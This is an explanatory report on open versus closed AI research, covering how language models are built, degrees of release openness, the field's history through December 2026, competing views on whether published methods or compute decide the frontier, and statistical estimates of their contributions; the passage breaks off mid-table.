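# Open and closed AI research: how much frontier progress depends on publication, and whether a lab's country predicts its progress

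## What open and closed mean in AI research, and how the field came to be divided

Open AI research lets outsiders study and reuse the methods, code, data or trained models behind an AI system. Closed AI research keeps some or all of these inside the organisation that produced them. Few developers release everything or nothing. In the late 2010s, companies commonly released the language models they described in papers. As of December 2026, the most capable models come from American companies that sell access and publish little about how they built them, while a group of mostly Chinese companies lets anyone download models that are some months behind.

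### How a large language model is made

A large language model is a program that takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each token that might come next. These probabilities depend on a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights, which start out random and are adjusted during training. Anyone who has the trained weights and enough hardware can run the model.

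Developers begin with an architecture, the design that fixes how the weights combine with the input. Nearly all current language models use some form of the Transformer, in which each position in a text can draw information from other positions. Developers also need data, most of which comes from web pages, with the rest from sources such as books, code and academic papers. Much of the work is in filtering the text, removing duplicates and choosing how much of each source to include.

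The longest stage is pretraining. The model predicts each next token in the collection, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the tokens that came next more probable. This produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers first train it to imitate good answers, then train it on pairs of better and worse answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

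In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report figures for each of these stages for a 32-billion-parameter model they built at the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit. They pretrained it on about 5.5 trillion tokens. They then trained it on smaller sets of about 100 billion tokens, chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and on another 100 billion to help it handle long documents. All this took about 47 days on as many as 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, and post-training took roughly nine more. At $2 per chip-hour, the total cost is $2.75 million. That figure covers training the model with the finished method but excludes most of the research needed to develop that method.

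Researchers measure the size of such an effort by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in the training run. A common estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

This gives about 3 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI trained on 300 billion tokens. The larger of the two original Transformer models, from 2017, took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth as much. A published training method is therefore of limited use to a group that cannot afford the compute to follow it.

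A developer can publish or withhold each part of an AI system separately. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023), written at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, groups the parts by what outsiders can do with them. Access to the model itself lets people use and adapt it. Training data, evaluation results and records of how the developer collected the data help them judge its risks. A technical paper, the training code, the configuration settings and the logs help them rebuild it. Privacy, consent and intellectual property are reasons to withhold the data, while competition and fear of misuse are reasons to withhold the code and training method.

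### Degrees of openness

Solaiman arranges releases on a scale of six levels, from closed to open. At the first level, only the developer can use the system, as with DeepMind's language model Gopher. The second is staged release, in which the developer releases successive versions over months and watches for misuse. The third is hosted access through a website or app. The fourth is access through an API, which lets other programs send requests to the system and allows more systematic testing and sometimes limited adaptation. The fifth is downloadable models, and the sixth is fully open systems, with every component available. More open releases make outside research and auditing easier but make misuse harder to control.

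Three terms cover most cases. A closed model can be used only through its developer's service, because the weights are private. The developer may publish a full account of the method, a technical report made up mainly of test scores, or nothing. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download and run, though its data and training code may be secret. A fully open model is released with its weights, training data, code and recipe.

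Olmo 3 belongs to the last group. The Allen Institute released the final weights, the intermediate versions saved during training, the training and evaluation code, and the training logs. It also released the exact mix of text for each training stage and 9 trillion tokens of cleaned source text from which it drew the pretraining mix. Researchers can use these to trace a piece of the model's reasoning back to texts it trained on, or to restart training from the middle with different data. Other fully open models include Pythia from the research collective EleutherAI, Hugging Face's SmolLM and the Swiss model Apertus.

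Such releases are rare. In *OLMo* (2024), the paper on the institute's first such model, Groeneveld and colleagues observed that most earlier efforts had released only the weights and the code for running them. Two years later that was still the usual practice. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires open-source AI to come with information about its training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that met this requirement, though people often call these models "open source."

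Some models fall between open and closed. Lambert, a researcher who helped build Olmo and argues for more openness, gives Nvidia's Nemotron models as an example in the lecture *Open Language Models* (2026), since Nvidia releases much of the training data but not all of it. Open-weight models also differ in how freely businesses can use them. DeepSeek publishes weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone modify and sell the model. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 requires companies that sell access to the model to negotiate a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million.

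### Publishing an idea and releasing a model

Open publication means describing a method in a paper, report or code release in enough detail for others to use it. It is separate from releasing a model's weights, and a lab can do either without the other.

OpenAI described GPT-3 in detail but kept the weights and offered the model only through an API. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gives the number of layers (96), the batch size, the learning rate and the share of each source in the training data, 60% of it filtered web pages. It also discloses a bug that had left some test questions in the training text. A rival with enough money could learn from the paper how to build a similar model, but a student without that money had no way to examine GPT-3's weights.

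The opposite combination is now common. Alibaba lets anyone download Qwen 3, but outsiders do not know what text it was trained on, and Alibaba did not release the base model behind the 32-billion-parameter version. As Ettinger and colleagues point out, the leading open work on reinforcement learning builds on open-weight models with undisclosed pretraining data. If that data contained the test questions, training with meaningless rewards can raise scores as much as training with correct ones, and outside researchers cannot check whether it did. Competitors can run, adapt and probe a model once they have its weights, but the weights alone do not show them how to make a better one.

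### From the Transformer to December 2026

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), written mostly by researchers then at Google, introduced the Transformer. The paper gives the architecture's equations, the datasets, the optimiser settings and the hardware. The larger model trained in three and a half days on a single machine with eight graphics chips. Many university groups could have repeated the experiment.

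OpenAI also began as an open lab. When it was founded in 2015, it said it would encourage its researchers to publish code and would share any patents with the world, according to Björkegren's economics paper *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2026). It released the code and weights of its first language model, GPT-1. It was more cautious with GPT-2 in 2019, citing the danger of influence campaigns, and released four sizes of the model over nine months. Solaiman's timeline marks GPT-2 as the turning point, after which developers more often limited access to language models and large companies closed their strongest ones.

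Björkegren dates secrecy about both weights and training procedures from GPT-3. This is right for the weights but seems too early for the procedures, given how much Brown and colleagues disclosed about the model's training. The clearer break came in March 2023, when OpenAI (2023) withheld GPT-4's size, data and training method from its *GPT-4 Technical Report*, citing competition and safety.

Meta, the owner of Facebook, moved toward openness instead in the same weeks. On 24 February 2023 it announced Llama, sharing code and training details and offering the weights to approved researchers. Solaiman had warned that month that such restrictions are unreliable, because researchers pass files around within their own circles. On 3 March someone leaked the weights. Meta first tried to get the copies taken down, but on 18 July it released Llama 2 for open download. Developers built many variants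 on it, and the French company Mistral and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek followed with their own open-weight models.

In January 2025 DeepSeek published both a strong model and much of its method. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the company trained a model to reason at length by rewarding correct final answers to problems in mathematics, coding and logic. During this training, an experimental version, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on a 2024 American mathematics competition. The revised paper lists the learning rate, the number of attempts per question and the number of training steps. DeepSeek also released the weights, along with smaller models made by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Lambert still classes DeepSeek as an open-weight developer because it did not release the data needed to repeat the work from the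 beginning.

Lambert's timeline of important open-weight models suggests that the lead passed to Chinese labs, though it is one person's selection. The four entries for 2023 come from Meta and Mistral. Five of the six for 2025 are Chinese, the exception being OpenAI's gpt-oss, and so are all four for 2026.

Meta changed its policy on open weights twice in 2026. Fortune (April 2026) reported the launch of Muse Spark, which was the company's first AI model without open weights, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. By August Meta had released a family of small open models and announced that it would open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, as Fortune (August 2026) reported. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also published a long essay calling for American open models to compete with Chinese ones. On 1 December Amazon (2026) introduced Ergo, an open-weight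 model for software engineering and office tasks.

The frontier is the highest capability that any released model has reached by a given date. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was at the frontier, according to the index that *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used to compare models over time. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models. It lagged by about three months, meaning that a closed model had first reached its score that much earlier. Ergo led the American open-weight models. These rankings cover only released models, and Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones.

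The main developers and their policies, as of early December 2026, are these:

| Lab | Country | Main models | What it releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Claude | Closed models |
| OpenAI | United States | GPT | Closed leading models; open weights for gpt-oss |
| Google | United States | Gemini, Gemma | Gemini closed; open weights for Gemma |
| Meta | United States | Llama, Muse | Open weights for Llama; Muse Spark closed at first, with an open-weight version later |
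| Amazon | United States | Ergo | Open weights |
| Nvidia | United States | Nemotron | Open weights and much of the training data |
| Allen Institute for AI | United States | Olmo | Fully open models |
| Mistral | France | Mistral | Open weights for many models |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek | Open weights, permissive licence |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi | Open weights; Kimi K3 licence has a revenue threshold |
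| Z.ai (Zhipu) | China | GLM | Open weights |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen | Open weights for many models |

American labs' models cover the whole range of openness, from Claude to Olmo, whereas the Chinese labs in the table are all known for open weights. Comparing closed and open-weight models therefore largely means comparing American and Chinese companies, which differ in much besides their release policies. A lab's rank is also weak evidence of where its ideas came from. A closed lab at the top may rely heavily on spillovers, knowledge that other labs produced and that it uses without paying for, and a lab that trails by three months may lack chips rather than ideas. Two questions therefore need separate answers: how much does frontier progress depend on openly published research and openly released models, and does a lab's country predict how far it will advance?

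## The main views and where they disagree

Writers on AI hold three main views on how much frontier progress depends on publication. Some say it depends on shared published work, so secrecy slows everyone. Others say that compute determines which labs lead, while publication mostly affects who can follow them. A third group regards private know-how as a real advantage that labs and governments should guard. Many writers think national conditions determine how far a lab can go, though they disagree about whether those conditions favour the United States or China. Others consider national labels misleading, because people, papers and models cross borders.

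### The frontier rests on shared research

Lambert set out the case for openness in August 2025 in *Towards American Truly Open Models*, an essay in his newsletter Interconnects. It launched the ATOM Project, a campaign for open models built in the United States. The argument has four steps:

1. Open research led to the main ideas behind today's models, including the Transformer.
2. To find the next ideas, researchers need strong models that they can take apart and retrain. Weights and data are "the core currency of recent AI research".
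3. A few companies can try only some of the promising ideas, and they spend most of their resources on the next model. Researchers outside them work on ideas that may pay off in two, five or ten years.
4. When labs stop sharing, fewer people can improve on the best systems, and progress slows.

Lambert admires the models that closed American companies build, but writes that "closed labs make closed research". Google invented the Transformer and then shared it, and Lambert thinks such sharing is now normal among Chinese companies and increasingly rare among American ones. As a remedy, Lambert proposes at least one American lab devoted to open models, with 10,000 or more leading chips.

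This is a claim about the pace of research over many years, so the present lead of closed labs does not refute it. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, expects that lead to continue and says open models matter most for basic research and for spreading AI around the world, both of which move more slowly than the frontier. The fourth step is the hardest to establish. Closed labs employ many researchers who share ideas with one another, and a decline in public research slows them only if they still draw on it. The Transformer was published in 2017, before the leading labs became secretive, so it cannot show that they still use public research.

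Open release might even slow frontier progress, for economic reasons. In a July 2026 Interconnects essay on Moonshot's Kimi K3, Lambert quoted Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI and personally supports open models, as calling open-weight models "inherently decelerationist". Strong open-weight models push down the prices that closed labs can charge, which leaves those labs with less profit to reinvest and lowers their value to investors. Lambert agrees and welcomes the result, because AI would spread through the economy faster while society had more time to deal with new capabilities. The objection applies mainly to released weights. A lab that published its methods but kept its weights private would not give customers a free substitute for its product, though it would help rivals build competing products.

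In the July 2024 essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Mark Zuckerberg made the broader case that open models would give more people the benefits of AI and keep power from concentrating in a few companies. He also expected outside developers to improve Meta's own models. He said that releasing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue, because the company did not depend on selling access to models (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*). Openness therefore put less revenue at risk for Meta than for OpenAI or Anthropic.

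A year later Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", citing the safety risks of superintelligence. In the August 2026 essay that accompanied Meta's return to open weights, Zuckerberg opposed restricting foreign open models and asked Washington to remove hurdles for American ones, according to Nolan's *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (2026). Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the release of an 816-billion-parameter model's weights on 15 October. The licence limits commercial use. Meta plans to keep a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, proprietary, according to Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026).

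These reversals suggest that Meta's openness has depended on its business position at least as much as on a belief that progress requires sharing. Meta also distilled its small open models of August from the larger Muse Spark, which was closed at the time, so those open models depended on a closed one.

### Compute decides the frontier

Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, thinks labs with about a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't make up the difference by making better use of what they have. In his essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), he concludes that "compute is the biggest factor" in which companies can compete at the frontier.

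The reasoning is easier to follow as a product. What a lab can achieve depends on its effective compute:

effective compute = compute × efficiency of its methods.

If one lab has ten times the compute of another, the smaller lab can match it only if its methods are ten times as efficient. As Ho points out, a published method that doubles efficiency leaves the ten-fold compute gap unchanged if both labs benefit equally.

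To narrow the gap between large and small labs, a published method would have to help the smaller lab more, and Ho sees little reason to expect that. The large labs read the academic literature and can copy from open models. Researchers move between large and small labs in both directions. Some methods, including the Transformer, save more compute as training runs grow, so they help the larger lab more. Labs also need compute to find out which ideas work, and they spend more of it on experiments than on anything else. Ho thinks this need for compute is why Google and OpenAI produced so many of the notable advances, including the first models trained to reason at length. Distillation is the main exception because it helps weaker labs more than the leaders, but Ho guesses that it narrows a tenfold gap without closing it.

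On this view, publication matters a great deal to labs that trail the frontier but does little to change who leads. A lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute would fall much further back if it also had to rediscover every method.

The compute view has to account for a surprise. The three leading American labs have vastly more resources than the developers of open-weight models, and many observers expected their lead to grow. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, Lambert wrote that it had not done so. His February essay had suggested a possible reason, which is that performance rises with the logarithm of compute. In simplified form,

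score = a + b × log(effective compute),

where *a* and *b* are constants. A lab with a tenth of the leader's effective compute then scores *b* × log 10 lower, whether both labs are small or both are huge. The gap in scores stays the same for as long as the ratio does. Ho guesses that the ratio of American to Chinese compute has in fact changed little, while warning that data on the companies' total budgets are scarce.

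The compute view therefore predicts a steady gap if the ratio is steady. If a follower gained ground while the ratio stayed the same, that would be evidence against the view, unless distillation explained the gain. Moonshot's Kimi K3 may be such a case. In the July essay for Interconnects, Lambert judged that it had cut the lag to perhaps three to five months, although Moonshot had far fewer resources than OpenAI or Anthropic. But Chinese labs have also had fewer users to serve, so they could devote a larger share of their chips to training. The gap in training compute may therefore be smaller than the gap in budgets.

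Ho holds the conclusion loosely. The evidence is limited, and a large enough breakthrough in methods could still let a smaller lab compete.

### Private know-how is worth guarding

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave methods much more weight in his essay *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). In its chapter on security, *Lock Down the Labs*, he argued that labs were already developing the methods they would use to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any mental work a person can. He also argued that these breakthroughs would matter more than a cluster of chips ten or a hundred times larger.

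A secret method that is ten times as efficient gives its owner the same advantage as ten times as many chips. A rival who obtains the method removes that advantage without buying more chips. Aschenbrenner concluded that labs needed to protect their methods even sooner than their weights. He argued that the theft of GPT-4's weights would matter little in the long run because better models would replace GPT-4, whereas the methods under development would be used in those better models. He also wrote that labs still judged their security by the standards of "random tech startups".

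Governments did not react as Aschenbrenner predicted in his essay. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds the essay's forecasts about computing and energy more convincing than those about politics, and notes that commercial deals and looser export controls went against the predicted tightening of security. This leaves open whether the secrets were as valuable as Aschenbrenner believed.

Others have since made more moderate versions of the argument. In May 2025 Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told a House subcommittee that the government had "a critical national security interest" in protecting leading AI companies' trade secrets. CSET's *Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on the Judiciary* gives equal weight to the government's interest in understanding and monitoring what these companies are building. Toner sees no necessary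 conflict between the two interests. A lab could keep a method from its rivals and still disclose it to officials.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, sets out what such protection would involve. It defines five levels of security to match five levels of attacker, and lists 44 ways an insight could leak. Methods are harder to protect than weights because weights are very large files, whereas someone can pass on the core of a method in conversation or read it off a screen. The lower levels of protection resemble good practice that most frontier labs may already follow. Stopping the most capable states could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting of staff, and limits on travel, remote work and communication.

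Some of these measures would hamper the lab's own research, so they are worth adopting only if the secret is valuable enough. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave that judgement to each organisation. The answer depends heavily on how long the secret would last. Lambert says people in Silicon Valley go home and chat with friends about their models' latest technical secrets. If that is typical, leading labs may keep an idea from the public for much longer than from one another.

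Selling access to a model also lets rivals distil it, which means training their own models on its outputs, without needing its weights or a description of the method. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that Chinese developers who distil American models can make "faster and larger capability gains than they would independently" while saving their scarce chips for other work (CNAS, 2026). Toner (2026), in testimony to a Senate committee, found strong evidence of the practice but called it far from the only factor in Chinese progress. Lambert thinks it contributed little to Kimi K3. If CNAS is right about the size of the effect, labs that want to preserve a lead would have to restrict who can use their best models as well as what they publish.

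### National conditions decide

The case for an American advantage begins with chips. In a policy paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic, which competes with Chinese labs and so has an interest in the matter, calls compute "the most important ingredient for developing frontier AI models". It argues that democracies lead in compute because American and allied companies developed the technology and American export controls keep the best chips from China. An article in Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis that puts the American share of the world's high-end AI compute at about 74% and China's at 14%.

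Money could make this advantage last. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, Lambert expects closed American labs to draw clearly ahead, mainly because revenue attracts investment to pay for further improvement. Lambert expects Chinese open-weight labs to run short of funds first, possibly before the end of 2026. Closed labs also have many customers who use their agents at work, and training on how those customers respond could improve the models in ways that are hard to copy. Ho adds that leading companies can run more copies of the best AI models to speed up their own research, which could widen the gap even if the difference in compute stayed the same.

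Writers who see an advantage for China argue that the same chip shortage has made Chinese labs efficient and that open release partly makes up for it. In *Two Loops* (2026), the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes how open release helps. Most Chinese labs release their weights and charge low prices, so many developers adopt their models. Wide adoption leads to improvements, which attract more users. The commission concludes that this open ecosystem lets China innovate close to the frontier despite limited compute.

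Lambert observes that many Chinese labs also build directly on one another's published innovations and have closer ties to universities than American labs do, so good methods can become standard quickly. In the July 2026 essay for Interconnects, he judged Chinese labs "far more capital efficient", having raised orders of magnitude less money than American ones. He thought Kimi K3 should raise most people's estimate of the chance that China could lead outright.

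Lambert acknowledges that part of that efficiency may come from following other labs. Reproducing a known result costs less than discovering it because the follower skips the failed experiments. This saving would shrink if a Chinese lab reached the frontier and had nobody to follow. Lambert thinks a lab that concentrates on catching up might still end up with the stronger model, just as a student model can surpass its teacher.

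Other writers describe China's advantage as structural or strategic. According to Lambert's *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List* (2026), Kevin Xu argued in June 2025 that China has structural advantages in open-source AI, and in March 2026 published a history of Chinese open-source work before AI. At the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Williams (2026) warns in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that the American bet on frontier models may be losing to cheaper, open alternatives. Osaji (2026) argues in *China Is Running a Different AI Race* that Beijing does not expect the country with the strongest model to become the dominant AI power, and is promoting cheap, open-weight systems that are easy to export.

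Much of this concerns how widely people use Chinese models. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* argues that openness has let these models catch up in adoption and global reach, though they generally trail the best American ones. A country could lead in adoption and remain behind in capability. Wide adoption suggests that China's labs will advance further only if it makes the next model better. The commission asserts that it does, which is plausible because outside developers find faults and contribute improvements. But anyone can run an open-weight model without telling its developer, so the developer may learn less from its users than a closed lab does.

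It is also unclear how far openness is a lasting national trait. Lambert says Chinese labs first released weights to win attention, users and feedback. Xi Jinping publicly committed the country to open-source AI only in July 2026. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) of the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute that follows Chinese policy, call official support for open weights a deliberate response to China's compute deficit. They think Beijing is moving towards a system in which labs release basic models freely, frontier models face security reviews and the most sensitive ones stay inside China. Under such rules, Chinese labs might become less open as they approached the frontier.

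Another article in Just Security also criticizes the American version, arguing that a policy of controlling key technologies such as advanced chips is "designed for a world that no longer exists". It cites China's open-weight models as evidence of the policy's limits.

### National labels mislead

The case against national labels draws on observations by people who mostly hold one of the other views. Labs in the United States and China use the same tools and ideas. When Llama was the strongest open-weight model, researchers in both countries experimented on it, and Lambert thinks what they learned influenced later models. Researchers now use Qwen in the same way. In the July essay for Interconnects, he traced one architectural idea from academic work in 2024 into Chinese and American models by mid-2026. If a Chinese lab improves an idea from an American university and an American company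 then adopts the improvement, it makes little sense to credit the result to either country.

A country's access to compute can also change. Chinese labs can rent foreign chips through the cloud, obtain smuggled ones or buy more from domestic manufacturers as these improve. Ho therefore analyses labs by how much compute they have, and warns that "compute-poor" may not always mean Chinese. Not every American lab is rich in compute, either. The Allen Institute trained Olmo 3 on about a thousand chips.

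Labs within one country also differ a great deal. In July 2026 Lambert ranked Moonshot third among the world's labs and Z.ai fifth, ahead of both Meta and Google DeepMind. Google and Meta had far more money than either Chinese company. A ranking at one date depends on who has just released a model, but in this one, being based in the US and having a huge budget did not guarantee a place near the top. That is also hard to explain with a simple version of the compute view.

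Borders still affect which models people use. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), a study of scientists' choice of models for research, found that papers from Chinese institutions were substantially more likely to use Chinese open-weight models. They were no more likely to use other open-weight models, so a general preference for openness does not explain the pattern. Scientists outside China are also increasingly using Chinese models. Ideas may therefore spread easily between countries, while habits, contacts and institutions keep some of their effects local.

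### Which views are compatible

Shared research could determine how fast the whole field advances, while compute determines how the labs rank. A published method raises the efficiency of every lab that adopts it without changing the ratios between them. Lambert can therefore consistently campaign for open research and expect closed American labs to pull ahead.

The argument for an American advantage is largely the compute view combined with where chips and capital are now. If that is all it is, country is a stand-in for compute, and a Chinese lab with as much compute as OpenAI should do about as well. People who believe that national labels mislead could accept this but would reject the further claim that something about being American or Chinese makes a lab better at turning compute into capability.

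The argument that Chinese labs gain an advantage by sharing their work depends on an extra premise, because American labs can also read Chinese papers and download Chinese models. The advantage lasts only if Chinese labs take up one another's work faster than American labs do, or if much of the sharing happens through personal contact and ties to universities.

Aschenbrenner and Lambert agree that methods matter greatly and that rivals can use them once they are known. They disagree about whether a lab gains more from other people's work than it loses by revealing its own. The answer may depend on the lab's position. A lab that trails has less to lose than a leader, and much to gain from users, attention and outside help. This would fit the behaviour of the Chinese labs, and of Meta, which returned to openness after its models fell short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic.

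The sharpest factual conflict is between Aschenbrenner and Ho, over how large an advantage secret breakthroughs give a lab and how long it lasts. Aschenbrenner expected such breakthroughs to outweigh a tenfold or hundredfold difference in chips. Ho doubts that better methods can offset even a tenfold difference, partly because other labs soon have them too.

### The questions that divide them

Four factual questions separate these views:

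1. How much progress comes from shared ideas? Researchers can estimate how much of the improvement in AI came from larger training runs and how much from better methods. If larger runs account for nearly all of it, publication cannot matter much. A large share for methods would fit both Lambert's view and Aschenbrenner's, so it is also necessary to know which of the important methods were public.

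2. Do closed labs use open work? Lambert's argument requires that they do, because otherwise a decline in public research would leave the frontier untouched. If closed labs take only minor components from outside and develop the decisive methods themselves, they could keep advancing alone. Their secrecy makes this difficult to observe.

3. Does secrecy slow rivals? The useful comparison is between the time that other labs took to match published methods and the time they took to match methods that the inventor withheld. Long delays for withheld methods would support those who want to guard them. If rivals need only a few months either way, because staff talk and a finished product shows what is possible, secrecy costs the field some openness and gains the lab little.

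4. Does country matter once compute is counted? American labs tend to have more chips, so their lead over Chinese labs does not by itself reveal an effect of country. The test is to compare labs that had similar compute in different countries. If Chinese labs do better than their compute predicts, something else about their situation is helping them, such as efficiency, domestic sharing or distillation from American models. If the difference disappears, a lab's compute is a better guide to its prospects than its nationality.

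## How much progress comes from shared ideas: the statistical estimates

Two teams at MIT have tried to separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods. One compared the scores of hundreds of released models and concluded that compute explains most of the advance at the frontier. The other retrained small models with old and new methods and traced most of the gain in efficiency to two ideas, both openly published. The findings are compatible because one of these ideas, the Transformer, made additional compute more valuable.

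### A regression on 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Most are open-weight models from a public leaderboard that Hugging Face ran. They compared each model's training compute with its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, after adjusting the scores so that random guessing earns zero. They excluded models trained to reason at length because training compute does not include the large amount of compute these models use while answering.

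They fitted this equation to the data:

log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder.

The log-odds of a score *p* are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Percentages would fit a straight line badly, because a model that already scores 95% has little room to improve. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, explain why scores follow an S-shaped curve. Suppose a correct answer takes *T* tokens and the model must get every one right. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text, and the part of the loss that training can remove falls as a power of compute *C*. Accuracy is then roughly

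exp(−*T* × *A* × *C*^(−α)),

where *A* and α are constants. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, this rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears 100%. Log-odds turn such a curve into something close to a straight line.

Each term in the regression stands for a possible source of better scores:

- The compute term measures scaling. Tenfold compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds.
- The period effect measures shared progress, meaning how much better models became over time at the same compute and from the same developer. The team divided the data into three periods, the first ending in September 2023 and the last beginning in July 2024.
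- The developer effect measures what the title calls "secret sauce". It is positive if a company's models score higher than their compute and date predict, perhaps because of better data or engineering. Ten major companies have their own effects, and small developers serve as the baseline.
- The remainder covers whatever is particular to one model, such as fine-tuning for a certain kind of task.

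The formula 10^(effect / 0.79) converts any effect into an equivalent multiple of compute. The period effect, which represents shared progress, is 0.69 for the last period, so a developer in early 2023 would have needed about 7.5 times as much compute as one in late 2024 to reach the same score.

Differences between developers were larger. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, and that Microsoft and Nvidia, the most efficient companies, used it about 61 times as efficiently. Models from the same company also varied widely. After allowing for release date, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency performed as well as one at the 10th percentile would have with 41 times as much compute.

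### What the coefficients mean for a score

Take a model that scores 20%, which is −1.39 in log-odds. Training it with ten times the compute adds 0.79 and raises the score to about 35%. Shared progress adds slightly less:

0.79 × log₁₀(7.5) ≈ 0.69,

which raises the score from 20% to about 33%. Multiplying compute by 5,000 adds

0.79 × log₁₀(5,000) ≈ 2.92,

which takes the model from 20% to about 82%. A 7.5-fold gain in efficiency is large, but it adds less than a quarter as much to the log-odds as a 5,000-fold increase in compute.

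That increase is roughly what Mertens and colleagues found between the top models in their first and last periods. Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 30.2% and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 84.6%, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. Scaling contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and developer effects 0.3. The remainder was −1.3, because GPT-4.5 scored lower than its compute, date and developer would predict. By their method, compute accounts for 77% of Llama 2's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's, which they summarise as 80–90% at the frontier.

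Methods mattered much more for small models. The least compute a major developer used to reach a score of about 15% fell 50-fold over the period. Using less compute lowered the log-odds by 1.4, but shared progress added 0.7 and developer effects 0.8, so the score rose slightly. The team concludes that a company or country is unlikely to keep a lead at the frontier without better access to compute, but that good methods let developers match existing capabilities with smaller, cheaper models.

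### How firm these figures are

OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute. For 16 models, the team relied on estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai, which they acknowledge are very uncertain. If the estimate for GPT-4.5 were ten times too high, the contribution of scaling would fall from 2.9 to about 2.1, and the unexplained remainder would shrink from −1.3 to about −0.5. Overestimating compute would produce a large negative remainder, although GPT-4.5 may simply have been inefficient.

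The team repeated the analysis without those 16 models. The best remaining model was DeepSeek-V3, whose developer disclosed its size and training data volume. Scaling now contributed 1.5 and shared progress 0.7, so compute was still the larger factor, but by about two to one instead of four to one. That ratio is approximate because the published contributions in this version do not add up to the change in score.

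A comparison that starts from Llama 2 starts below the frontier, because OpenAI had released GPT-4, a stronger model, months earlier, in March 2023. It therefore probably exaggerates how much compute the leading labs added.

The estimate that shared progress brought a gain of 7.5 times depends heavily on which models are included. The coefficients for the 122 models from major developers imply a gain of only about 2.2 times, which is statistically indistinguishable from no gain. Those for the 61 larger models in that group imply about 51 times, because among them tenfold compute adds only 0.47 to the log-odds. Oddly, the regression also shows no shared progress after mid-2024, since the period effect is 0.70 for the middle period and 0.69 for the last. Most of the models in the data are small, and many of these are variants of the same base models, so their average may not have reflected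 the best methods then in use.

The regression also can't settle whether the leading closed labs have valuable secrets. OpenAI's developer effect is 0.81 with a standard error of 0.69, and Anthropic's is 0.74 with a standard error of 0.66, so either company could be far more efficient than a small developer or no better. The effects for Microsoft and Nvidia are much clearer. Part of such an effect may come from distillation, since a model's compute count leaves out the compute used for the larger model it was distilled from.

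The "shared" progress in the period effect includes any improvement that spread widely, whether developers read about it in a paper, learned it from a new colleague or discovered it independently. If only one company makes good use of a published method, the benefit appears in that company's effect instead. The study therefore measures how widely gains spread but doesn't show how they spread.

### The ideas behind the gains in efficiency

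Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, had estimated a much larger gain over a longer period. They found that between 2012 and 2023, better methods cut the compute language models needed for a given performance by a factor of about 22,000, halving it roughly every eight months. Even so, they judged that better methods had contributed less to the models' improvement than the growth of compute had.

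In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions produced that gain. They expressed the value of each invention as a compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs compute *C* to reach some level of performance and a new one needs *C* / *f*, the gain is *f*, so a method that halves the compute has a gain of 2. Researchers usually treat *f* as a fixed number, but Gundlach and colleagues allowed it to change with *C*.

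They began with ablations, experiments that replace one part of a system to see how much worse it performs. Using a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, they measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss:

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising values before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| Adjusting weights with the AdamW algorithm instead of the older SGD | 1.67 |
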